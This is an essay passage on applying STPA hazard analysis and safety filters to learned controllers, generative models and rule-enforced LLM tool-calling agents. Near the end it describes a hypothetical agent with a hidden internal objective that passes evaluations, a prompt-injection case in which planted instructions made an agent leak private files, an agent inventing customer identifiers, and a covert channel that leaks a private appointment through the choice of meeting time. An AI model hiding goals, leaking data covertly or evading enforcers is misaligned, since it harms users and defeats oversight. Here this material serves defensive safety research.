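The proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold, and STPA can identify ways they might fail. Several entries in the formation-flight analysis describe such failures, and the braking example shows how serious they can be. In each row below, the filter orders full braking when the estimated distance to the wall is 40 metres. The vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s except in the last row.

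| Assumption | Scenario in the flight analysis | Equivalent for the vehicle | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured state is correct | A sensor or position report is wrong | The wall is only 35 m away | 7.1 m/s |
| The filter acts in time | The filter falls out of step with the switch, or its calculation takes too long | Braking starts 0.5 s late | 10 m/s |
| The model matches the machine | The aircraft is outside the conditions the filter was designed for | The brakes deliver 2.5 m/s², not 5 | 14.1 m/s |
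| The machine starts in the safe set | The crew turns on the filter too late | The vehicle is travelling at 24 m/s | 13.3 m/s |

Engineers would not have found most of these scenarios by examining the barrier function, and they have to deal with each one by other means. In the flight analysis, the filter must check its inputs for implausible values, the components must share a clock, and the filter must hand over control to the pilot if it cannot find a safe command.

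This design depends on the pilot, who can look out of the window and notice that the instruments are wrong. That gives the wingman an independent check on its position, for which an aircraft with nobody on board would need a substitute. The analysis also assumes daylight, good visibility, no hostile interference and a lead aircraft that sticks to a planned manoeuvre. If the lead deviated from its plan, the "wall" could turn towards the wingman.

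A filter can also contribute to an accident, as the protection system at Moerdijk did, because it is a controller and can act at the wrong moment. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landing or mid-air refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

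False alarms can also remove the bound, which holds only while the filter is running. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary activation would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off.

Senczyszyn and colleagues object that such filters struggle with emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated during design. The objection holds for unexpected kinds of harm, because the filter enforces only the constraints its designers gave it, but not for unexpected sequences of commands, because the proof covers every sequence.

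### Newer filters for learned controllers

Engineers have since flown a barrier-function filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 and one of the two aircraft considered for Have Leash. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), the filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. The pilot was human, but the proof applies equally to all controllers, so a determined pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a neural network, although a network might exploit weaknesses that a person would not find. If the test points were independent trials, 14 successes would still allow a failure rate of up to 19%, so most of the confidence in the filter must come from the proof.

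A safety filter can make a machine less useful. If the network steers towards a goal behind an obstacle and the filter keeps pushing it back, the machine may get stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) simulated controllers of this kind, and many stopped beside an obstacle before reaching their destination. Training the controller and filter together reduced the problem while keeping the machine in its safe set. In STPA's terms, the original design avoided the collision hazard but led to another hazard, failure to carry out the planned operation.

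Other researchers have also moved the filter into training. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) includes it as a layer that the network's commands pass through during training. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed filters added after training are often too cautious. They train a network together with the settings of its safety constraints and build those constraints into its structure, so the network needs no separate filter when it runs. The method still requires a valid barrier function from the start.

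A barrier function is difficult to obtain in unfamiliar surroundings, where nobody can calculate the safe set in advance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a neural network to produce a new one each time a robot observes its environment. This introduces two weaknesses. The filter uses the slope of the barrier function to choose a command, so an error in the slope directly affects the robot's movement. A new observation can also shrink the safe set abruptly. For example, the vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with 40 clear metres ahead is safe, but if its sensors then detect an obstacle at 25 metres, the limit drops to 15.8 m/s and no command can prevent a collision. To keep the guarantee, the filter would have to treat any space the sensors cannot see as if it might contain an obstacle.

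*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) infers barrier functions from examples of experts at work. This helps when people can avoid a danger more easily than they can define it. But experts may avoid a place for reasons unrelated to safety, and they may never demonstrate what to do in an unusual emergency. If the learned function classifies a dangerous state as safe, the filter will allow the machine to enter it, even if the proof that the machine stays inside the learned safe set is valid.

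### Text, advice and code

A filter of this kind has three requirements: a definition of the unsafe states, a way to measure the current state, and a safe fallback from every state the machine is allowed to reach. Aircraft separation meets the first in one line. If two aircraft at the same altitude must stay 30 metres apart, the constraint is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0

No comparable formula defines harmful advice. A paragraph about a medicine's maximum dose could help a nurse but endanger someone planning an overdose. Its safety depends on the reader's knowledge and intentions, which the filter cannot measure. No one has a model of readers' responses that is as reliable as the physics of braking.

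The fallback of refusing to answer can also be dangerous, for example when someone needs to know how to stop severe bleeding. STPA would treat the refusal as an unsafe control action in that context. Engineers can often find a manoeuvre that keeps a robot or aircraft safe in a large range of situations, but when the output is advice, there may be no response that is safe for every possible reader.

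Computer code is easier to filter in some respects, because a filter can read a program exactly and run it in isolation. But Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A filter that accepts only programs with a proof of safety will reject many harmless ones. The proof must also cover the right property, since a program that correctly deletes old files may still delete the only copy of something important. Restricting a language-model agent's actions is more practical, because a program can check each action against rules before it takes effect.

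Even in robotics, the first requirement is harder to meet when people express constraints in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could recognise failures reliably enough to define a filter's unsafe states. The model with the highest overall accuracy classified 95% of the safe cases correctly but only 56% of the failures. Another, RoboBrain2.5-8B, got every safe case right and caught fewer than 2% of the failures. Missed failures are the worse error for a safety filter because they let dangerous commands through.

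*A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that barrier functions can keep learned robot controllers within a defined region even when the controllers behave unexpectedly. But it says that combining such filters with the varied and partly random outputs of large general-purpose models is an open challenge.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) adapts the approach to generative AI. It keeps the safety filter's monitor, fallback and rule for switching between them, but aims to steer the system back to safety instead of just refusing. The monitor and fallback come from an optimised value function, which scores how well each action preserves safety. The braking vehicle's score follows from the laws of motion, but a score learned from examples has no such basis, so engineers have to test how often it is wrong. Unless they can also prove a limit on its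 errors, the filter bounds the system's behaviour only under the test conditions.

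## Generative models and the process that trains them

A safety filter needs a definition of the unsafe states, and nobody has a reliable one for prose or pictures. Researchers who apply STPA to generative models have therefore looked mainly at the people, data and software around the model. Dobbe (2022) makes the general case for this in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that design choices about a model cannot make an AI system safe on their own, because harm also depends on who uses the system, for what, and under which rules. Training a model to score well on an objective only makes bad outputs less likely, and it combines many dangerous situations into one number without describing any of them.

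Dobbe sets out four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The authorities could act on the families, but the system relied on illegitimate inputs, took no account of what a false accusation would do to a household, and had no safeguards. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent families, but the ones it still accused would have needed a proper way to contest the decision.

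### Three systems and a guideline

In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon tried STPA on three systems with very different models. The simplest is a linear regression model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature infants at a Dutch hospital. It runs for research only, and doctors do not act on its warnings. Another system is an artificial pancreas, in which a reinforcement learning agent would choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. The last is a transformer-based model that generates images from text. The researchers drew three control structures for each system, covering different stages of its development and use. These are the ones for the two medical systems:

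| System and stage | Controllers | Controlled process | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: data preparation | Data teams, hospital database manager | Collected dataset | The data team puts an infant's records in the wrong group, sepsis or healthy |
| Sepsis: model development | Data scientists | Model selection, tuning and simulation | The data scientists choose the model's inputs before consulting clinicians |
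| Sepsis: clinical use | Physician | Laboratory and infant | The physician does not order a blood culture when the infant has sepsis |
| Insulin: operation | Learning agent, pump | Patient | The agent sets too large a dose |
| Insulin: design | Developer | Learning agent | The developer evaluates the agent too early |
| Insulin: patient care | Physician, caregiver, artificial pancreas | Patient | The physician prescribes the device to an unsuitable patient |

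In the sepsis case, hospital records contain some entries only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on those entries could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but its warning is useful only if it comes before anyone suspects sepsis.

The researchers turned this experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. It keeps the four steps of STPA and adapts each one. Its list of losses explicitly includes poor performance and social harms, such as loss of privacy or autonomy, as well as injury and damage. Leveson and Thomas already allow any loss that stakeholders care about, so naming these losses mainly prompts analysts to consider them.

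The control diagram has to allow for components that can change roles even if their code stays the same. The sepsis warning is feedback, and physicians are in charge, if they are free to ignore it. Once a hospital requires them to follow the warning, it becomes a command and the model moves above the physician in the diagram.

PHASE also draws the boundary of the analysis around the processes of building and using a model, rather than around the model alone. This is because developers decide on the data, the architecture and the measures of success, but those the researchers consulted had little insight into what a model had learned and little control over it. An optimiser that arose in training would be in the part that the guideline advises analysts not to rely on controlling.

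For the fourth step, PHASE adds loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change a model faster than its safeguards, and describes this class as unique to AI. But analysts using STPA already check whether a controller's algorithm has become wrong as the process around it changed, so the difference seems to be speed. A railway timetable, by comparison, changes a few times a year, and everyone can read the new one.

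Four people tried an early draft of the PHASE guideline. The researchers later taught it to graduate students and presented it at workshops, and used the feedback to revise it. The paper doesn't compare the hazards people find with and without PHASE. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, practitioners rarely use either STPA or FMEA on products with machine-learning components.

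### An image generator, stage by stage

The image-generator case comes from an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied both STPA and FMEA to a text-to-image product for artists. The researchers held workshops with 15 professional artists and interviewed eight people who build, evaluate or manage such models. They used what these people valued to derive six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. In their diagrams, a "responsible ML" team sets ethical and legal requirements and designs the filters for prompts and finished images, while a product team develops the model and filters its training data.

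| Stage | Main hazards | Unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | The dataset is poor, harmful or lacks diversity | 22 | The responsible ML team gives its filtering requirements too late |
| Combining the model with filters | The product generates the wrong image, an unsafe image or none | 16 | The responsible ML team designs a filter that blocks most of the prompts users want |
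| Making a video with the product | The filmmaker cannot make a suitable video, or the video spreads false and harmful information | 9 | The client gives the filmmaker requirements later than expected |

Each of the three STPAs covered one stage and took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or about 30 to 36 hours in total, on top of the workshops and interviews. That is little time to spend on a product with many users, but the result was a proof of concept. Rismani and colleagues describe their lists as incomplete, and none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

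Some of the social harms Rismani and colleagues found were already familiar. For instance, if a filter misses sexual images in the training data, people may be able to use the model to make sexual images of someone without consent. Filters that remove too much can also do harm. One meant to exclude other languages may delete new English words, or words that particular social groups use, so that the model serves artists from those groups badly. The researchers had not seen this problem widely discussed.

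FMEA also found the problem with new words, and listed 22 ways the data preparation could fail, the same number as STPA's unsafe control actions. FMEA covered the filtering steps one at a time, while STPA also covered communication between the teams. Requirements that arrive late can lead to all three hazards at the data stage, even if every filter works as designed.

STPA also exposed a missing feedback channel. In the diagram for the second stage, the product team adjusts the image model without seeing what the output filter blocks, so the team could keep making changes that the filter undoes. Crombie (2025) reports a similar pattern in an STPA of a language-processing system, in which inadequate feedback accounted for 25 of the 69 loss scenarios behind unsafe control actions.

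Many of the entries are less precise than those for the train door. "Too late", for example, has no meaning until someone adds a deadline. A project manager could check a more specific entry, such as "The responsible ML team gives its filtering requirements after the product team has begun training". The study also did not measure how often any filter fails, so it yields requirements for the product but does not bound its behaviour.

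The researchers left the image model's architecture out of the analysis because they found it hard to break into components or draw as a control structure. DeepSTPA had the same problem with its arrows between layers.

### Losses on which people disagree

People disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator, whereas a plane crash is clearly a loss. With image generators, a measure that prevents one loss also often causes another.

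Suppose an image generator receives a million prompts a day, of which 10,000 ask for something harmful. With a strict filter setting that catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 5% of the others, 500 harmful prompts get through and 49,500 legitimate ones are blocked. With a looser setting that catches 80% and wrongly blocks 1%, the figures are 2,000 and 9,900. The looser setting allows 39,600 more legitimate images a day, but also 1,500 more harmful ones. STPA records both kinds of error as hazards but provides no way to weigh one against the other. Analysts usually rank scenarios by severity, which doesn't help when an artist and a parent would rank these two in opposite orders. They might not even agree on which images are harmful, since some art is meant to offend.

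The choice of losses also determines what the analysis can report. *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) sorts the issues in the literature into seven groups, which include intellectual property and effects on the natural environment. The text-to-image study includes neither among its six losses, although it lists intellectual property lawyers as stakeholders. The study also begins after someone has obtained the source data. Training on an artist's work without permission would therefore not count as a loss unless the artist's complaint damaged somebody's reputation.

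*From Silos to Systems* argues that writing down the losses first cannot force an analyst to include all of them, but it makes omissions visible, so other people can object. Dobbe goes further and wants the people a system might harm to help design its controls. Any formal model fixes somebody's view of what matters, and without their involvement that view will tend to be the developer's. In the text-to-image study, the artists could say what they valued, but the researchers wrote the losses and carried out the analysis.

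### Commands in free text

The filmmaker controls the image model by typing prompts, so Rismani and colleagues treat a prompt as a control action. The train-door controller had four commands, whereas a 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words. Almost all of them are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to list.

Thomas deals with large tables by using abstract values, such as "moving" for every speed above zero. An analyst could group prompts in the same way, perhaps into sexual, violent, political, commercial and other. Five rows are easy to judge, but a user who refines an image over ten prompts can produce 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences of these groups. A few general rules might still cover most of them.

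Grouping prompts is the harder part. A speedometer can show a controller whether the train is moving, but a classifier has to infer what a prompt is asking for, and people who want a forbidden image will look for wording that it misreads. The analyst may correctly write that the product must not generate an image when the prompt asks for sexual content, but the product may still fail to recognise such a prompt. Enumeration remains useful for finding the rule, but somebody then has to measure how often the classifier misclassifies prompts.

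As with medical advice, some of the relevant context is not in the text. A filmmaker might use a realistic image of a mayor in handcuffs in a storyboard, while someone else posts the same image as news just before an election.

*From Silos to Systems* handles this by drawing the boundary around the making and publishing of a particular piece of work. The decision to publish then becomes a control action whose context an analyst can describe. This works for the storyboard, but a general-purpose image model has an open-ended range of uses, and each would need its own analysis.

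A table of commands also relies on the list of commands staying the same. This holds for a train door, which can't develop new capabilities. The PHASE guideline warns that generative systems can, and that these capabilities may amount to new control actions.

### Training as a control loop

STPA is easier to apply to the process that produces a model, because developers issue far fewer commands than users do. The design stage of the insulin case treats the developer as a controller, and DeepSTPA added loops for training. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also cites Ayvali (2025) as a demonstration of STPA during AI development. The analysis below is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. It uses the insulin agent and separates the developers from the training algorithm.

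The developers are at the top of the control structure. They build the simulator, set the reward, decide when training starts and stops, and approve the agent for release. Below them, the training algorithm changes the parameters of the network, which is the controlled process. Feedback travels upwards as loss values and as evaluations, which are tests that the developers run on the trained agent. Loss values are the numbers that training is meant to reduce, and are unrelated to STPA's losses.

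There are two hazards: the released agent gives a patient too much insulin [H-1], or too little [H-2]. Three of the unsafe control actions are:

- The developers continue training after the agent's doses for new patients have begun to get worse [H-1, H-2].
- The developers reward a rapid fall in glucose when the patient's glucose is already close to the lower safe limit [H-1].
- The developers do not repeat the evaluations when retraining has changed the agent's doses [H-1, H-2].

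The first is a command that goes on too long. After enough training, a network may start to fit the peculiarities of its simulated patients, and its doses for anyone else then get worse. Developers who test it only on the same patients will see its scores keep improving. The remedy is to keep some simulated patients out of training and stop training when the results for those patients stop improving.

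The second is a reward for the wrong behaviour, which can produce a dangerous agent even when the training algorithm works perfectly. *From Silos to Systems* describes a similar loss scenario, in which the reward favours a short-term drop in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

The third leads to a constraint that software could enforce by blocking the release of any agent that has changed since its last evaluation. This would bound the developers' actions. It would guarantee that an evaluation took place, but not that the evaluation could find the fault.

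### Two agents with the same scores

All of this feedback comes from the agent's outputs, so the developers can correct only faults that show up there. Suppose the agent receives two measurements of glucose, in millimoles per litre: b from a blood test and m from a monitor that the patient wears. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2, and the target is 6. Two trained agents each contain a small internal optimiser that compares possible doses u and picks the one with the lowest score:

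Agent A: |b − 2u − 6|

Agent B: |m − 2u − 6|

Agent A's objective is to bring the patient's blood value, b, to the target, while Agent B's is to bring the monitor's reading, m, to the same target. The simulated monitor is always accurate, so b and m are equal throughout training. The table compares this with a real monitor that reads 3 too high.

| Situation | Blood test | Monitor | Dose from A | Dose from B | Glucose after A's dose | Glucose after B's dose |
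|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 10 | 10 | 2 units | 2 units | 6 | 6 |
| Faulty monitor | 6 | 9 | None | 1.5 units | 6 | 3 |

A glucose level of 3 is dangerously low, but the developers could not have foreseen it from the simulator, because the two agents choose the same dose for every input in the training and evaluation data. Their loss values and test scores are therefore identical, as they were for the agents in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors. Any decision rule based on these scores will treat the agents alike, so the developers will release both or neither.

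The training algorithm can't distinguish the two objectives any better than the developers can, even though backpropagation works through the network's internal parameters. It uses those parameters only to calculate how to reduce an error in the output. Both agents already choose the best dose for every simulated patient, so there is no error to reduce, and training does not favour either objective.

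In Dobbe's terms, the developers can observe the agent's doses but not its objective. STPA can represent the resulting mistake. Barrett and colleagues include a loss scenario in which an AI system's goals differ from those its controller assumes, and they classify it as a failure of the controller's process model.

STPA can also suggest a test to distinguish these two agents. *From Silos to Systems* lists a faulty glucose monitor among the loss scenarios for the artificial pancreas. If the developers add faulty monitors to the simulator, agent B gives the wrong doses, its scores fall, and training can correct it. The test works because someone thought of a situation in which the two objectives lead to different doses. Another agent might give the same doses as agent A for every fault in the new simulator and differ only when, say, the blood test is wrong. To distinguish agents without knowing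 such a situation in advance, the developers would need feedback from inside the network that reliably identified which measurement its search was scoring.

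## A calendar agent whose tool calls are checked against rules

A safety filter has more information to check when a language model runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. The agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, send a message or change a file. Each call has a name and a list of inputs that a separate program can inspect, but somebody still has to decide which calls to stop. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use an adapted form of STPA to decide this.

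### Three tools and a leaked appointment

Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its `list_events` tool returns every event with its details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address.

Suppose the user schedules an appointment for noon the next day to treat a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent moves the meeting, but its email notifying the user's colleagues reveals the medical appointment.

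The leak happened because the agent passed information from one tool to another, and no enforceable rule specified what to leave out. All three tools worked correctly, and there was no attacker. But attackers can exploit the same gap. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

A second language model could screen each outgoing email, but it might fail to recognise a sensitive appointment from its title, or it might block harmless emails. Doshi and colleagues want to rule the leak out completely, even if the agent loses some autonomy and usefulness.

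### From stakeholders to specifications

This version of STPA starts with the people the agent affects and what they value. The analyst inverts each value to get a loss, then looks for behaviour that could lead to that loss. The analyst writes a requirement to prevent it and turns the requirement into a specification that a program can check.

| Step | Privacy | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | The other people attending the event |
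| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about every change to an event |
| Specification | Event details, and anything derived from them, are private to non-attendees; `send_email` must leave out whatever is private to the recipient | One `send_email` to every attendee directly follows each `update_event` |

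A program cannot enforce the privacy requirement as written, because the requirement does not define "private". The specification instead treats an event's details as private from anyone not on its list of attendees, which a program can look up. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so he may not see its details. This is only an approximation, because if the user has written a note about Bob's performance in the description of their meeting with him, the specification allows Bob to read it.

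Both specifications would fit in a table of unsafe control actions, although Doshi and colleagues do not make such a table or draw a control structure. The privacy specification forbids giving a hazardous command, and the notification specification forbids withholding a necessary one. If they had also considered timing, they would have found a gap. The notification specification applies even when a call to `update_event` fails, so the agent could announce a change that never happened.

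### Block, require, allow or ask

The specifications are enforced in four tiers:

- **Block:** private data may not flow into `send_email`.
- **Require:** after each `update_event`, the agent must email every attendee once.
- **Allow:** the first such email to each attendee does not need the user's approval.
- **Ask:** the user must confirm before private information goes into an email.

The aim is to interrupt the user only when a decision could lead to a loss, because people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them. A program separate from the agent has to intercept each call and apply the tiers, so the agent cannot ignore them.

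Blocking calls cannot guarantee a notification. The enforcer can refuse all other calls until the agent has sent the emails, but if the agent stops without sending them, nobody hears about the change. The enforcer would then have to send a standard message itself, just as the safety filter on an aircraft needs a fallback manoeuvre.

### Tracking private information

The privacy specification relies on information flow control, an established security technique that attaches labels to data and restricts where the data can go. The labels carry over when a program copies or combines the data. Let R(x) be the set of people who may read an item x. If the agent derives z from x and y, then at most

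R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

and the agent may email z to a person only if that person is in R(z).

R contains only the user for the medical appointment, and the user and Bob for the work meeting. After the agent calls `list_events`, both events are in the language model's context, the text it works from, and either could influence anything it writes next. A strict enforcer would therefore label all of the model's later output as readable only by the user. The agent then could not send Bob the new time of his own meeting, although the notification specification requires it to. The two specifications conflict, much like the train-door constraints when a fire breaks out on a moving train.

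Doshi and colleagues describe a conservative policy that blocks every email after a call to `list_events`. This prevents the leak, but the agent has to list events to find a clash, so it could never notify anyone. A more flexible design hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. The system could also ask the user to approve releasing the new time.

All of these options depend on accurate labels. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing and calling them. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP require at least three labels: what a tool can do, whether data is confidential, and whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted. An enforcer could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user about data labelled "unsure".

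MCP does not yet require such labels. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), a tool's annotations are only hints, and the software using the tool must treat them as untrusted by default. A proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft in spring 2026, and the charter of the MCP group working on annotations left open whether a tool's responses should carry them. The calendar agent needs labels on responses because `list_events` returns the medical appointment and the work meeting together, and a single label on the tool cannot distinguish them.

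### Searching every short run

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model instead of a working agent. They wrote the model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model represents the steps of a run, the tools, and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. A condition called `private_leak` is true if private data reaches a tool that should not receive it. Alloy's analyser searches all possible runs up to a fixed length for one where `private_leak` is true.

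Without the policies, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data was sent in an external email. With the policies and confirmation steps, it found none. It also confirmed that safe runs were still possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants. This second check is important because blocking every call would also prevent every leak.

If k is the maximum length of a run, the result is that

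`private_leak` is false in every run of at most k steps that follows the policies.

This is stronger than a test result because the search covers every run within the limit, so the result holds whatever the agent is trying to do. With three tools, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences of eight calls, before counting their contents and labels.

However, the paper does not state k, and the search would miss any leak that needs more than k steps. The step-by-step proof for a safety filter covers any number of steps. A similar argument might work here, by proving that no permitted call can send private data to the wrong person or remove the data's label.

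The result also holds only for these tools, and only if they behave as modelled. Some calendar services email attendees automatically when an event changes. If `update_event` did this and the model left it out, an agent could leak the appointment by writing it into the description of Bob's meeting, without calling `send_email`. A wrong label could also allow a leak, and the result would not apply to an agent that could reach the email server without going through the enforcer.

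### Rules around working agents

Doshi and colleagues left building the enforcer for later work. Three of them then took part in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested three agents with rules around their tools: an airline booking assistant, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records.

The medical assistant had no safety policy, so the researchers generated one. A language model wrote 50 requirements, and an automated STPA tool produced another 5,138 candidates. To keep the work manageable, the researchers took a random 4% of the candidates, merged similar ones and sampled again, which left 38. The final policy of 88 requirements therefore reflects only a small part of the STPA output, and no expert judged which hazards mattered most.

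Hong and colleagues judged that rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements on the agent's behaviour across the three assistants. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed information flow control or rules about the order of calls, the two methods in the calendar example.

Most of the other 33 depended on judgement. For example, the airline assistant must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot reliably detect whether a customer has done so. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer types exactly "compensation". This rule is enforceable, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

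The table shows how often agents broke enforceable requirements without the rules, and how many tasks they completed at the first attempt.

| Assistant | Model | Runs with a violation, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

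With the rules in place, violations fell to zero by construction, because the checks that count violations also block them. The agents did not become less useful, which is the more informative result. The gains for the car and medical assistants are statistically significant, while those for the airline assistant could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rules help because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can try something else.

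The researchers wrote these rules by hand, and for the medical assistant they implemented only 23. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model translate the same 88-requirement policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. They then replayed 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks. All 300 runs complied with the 23 handwritten rules, but the translated rules blocked 167 (55.7%).

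Mondl and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage of the policy. But the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record, and an assistant that can almost never update a record is not much use. Many of these runs may have broken a sensible requirement, such as getting confirmation before writing. Because the runs were recordings, the agent could not ask for confirmation after being blocked, so the experiment does not show how many tasks it could have completed.

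Cedar also checks each call without keeping a record of earlier ones. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of calls for future work, so enforcing the calendar's notification specification would need additional software.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about usefulness in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. They highlight an experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. They attribute this to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

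That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), gives little reason to blame the blocking. It tested two fairly small models on simulated airline and retail tasks, with and without a checker that knew the company's policy. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

| Model and task | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
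|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely even without the checker, so the checker cannot have caused the low rates. The 94% applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it counts individual proposals, so blocking the same forbidden call three times counts as three successes. Nearly all the retail tasks this model completed with the checker still involved a violation.

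The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one retail task, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. That agent had no checker, so it was not trying to get around a block.

Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule that rejects any identifier the agent did not retrieve earlier in the session. This resembles information flow control, except that it tracks where data came from instead of who may read it. Together with the results from Hong and colleagues, this proposal suggests that the low rates are due more to weak agents and an unreliable checker than to enforcing rules in general. However, the checker at least doubled the number of tokens the agents used.

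### Rules that do not mean what their authors intended

An enforcer can apply a rule perfectly and still fail if the rule is a wrong translation of the requirement. Dantas and colleagues cite results from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well language models translate puzzles about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting tiles into a formal planning language. GPT-4o translated only 24.8% correctly, and a smaller model with extra training on the task translated 34.2% correctly.

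The puzzles were not safety requirements and the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The type of error is still relevant, because checking that a translation runs does not show that it is correct. A planning program could solve 94.4% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, but most of them described a different puzzle from the one in the text.

Newer models do better on access rules. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6-Luna 200 requirements to translate into Cedar. It produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 66% of cases when working directly from the text, and in 89% with their method. In this method, a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, first approves a formal version of each small part of the requirement. The language model then writes the full policy, and a solver checks it against the approved parts.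 If the policy handles any request wrongly, the solver returns an example.

The solver can only compare the policy with what the reviewer approved. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, members of a band are allowed to download its new album. If the reviewer approves a rule that checks only for the role "band member", members of every other band can download it too, and no later check will catch the mistake. The calendar's privacy specification is similarly ambiguous, because "attendee" might or might not include someone who declined the invitation.

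### What an optimiser could do with permitted calls

The calendar rules are meant to bound the agent's actions so that no email carries data labelled private to someone who may not read it. Doshi and colleagues established this only for short runs of their model, while Hong and colleagues' rules put the same kind of bound on working agents. An internal optimiser could still pursue any objective through the calls the rules permit.

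Suppose the calendar agent's model contains an internal optimiser that scores schedules by how little time the user spends in meetings. The agent could move every meeting to a time when the other people can't attend, then email them all promptly. Every call would satisfy both specifications. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could reschedule important meetings or delete critical events, but neither specification prevents this. The analyst would have to add rules on which events the agent may move and when.

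An optimiser trying to reveal the medical appointment could do so more subtly through its choice of a new meeting time. An eight-hour working day has 16 half-hour slots, so the choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, enough to tell an accomplice which of 16 kinds of appointment the user has. A strict enforcer would block the email because the new time depends on private data, but the user would probably approve "Can we meet at 3 pm?" without suspecting anything. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that indirect flows like this make strict enforcement difficult. The enforcer could close this channel by choosing the time itself, for instance the first slot when everyone is free.

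## Coding agents inside AI companies and the loss of human control

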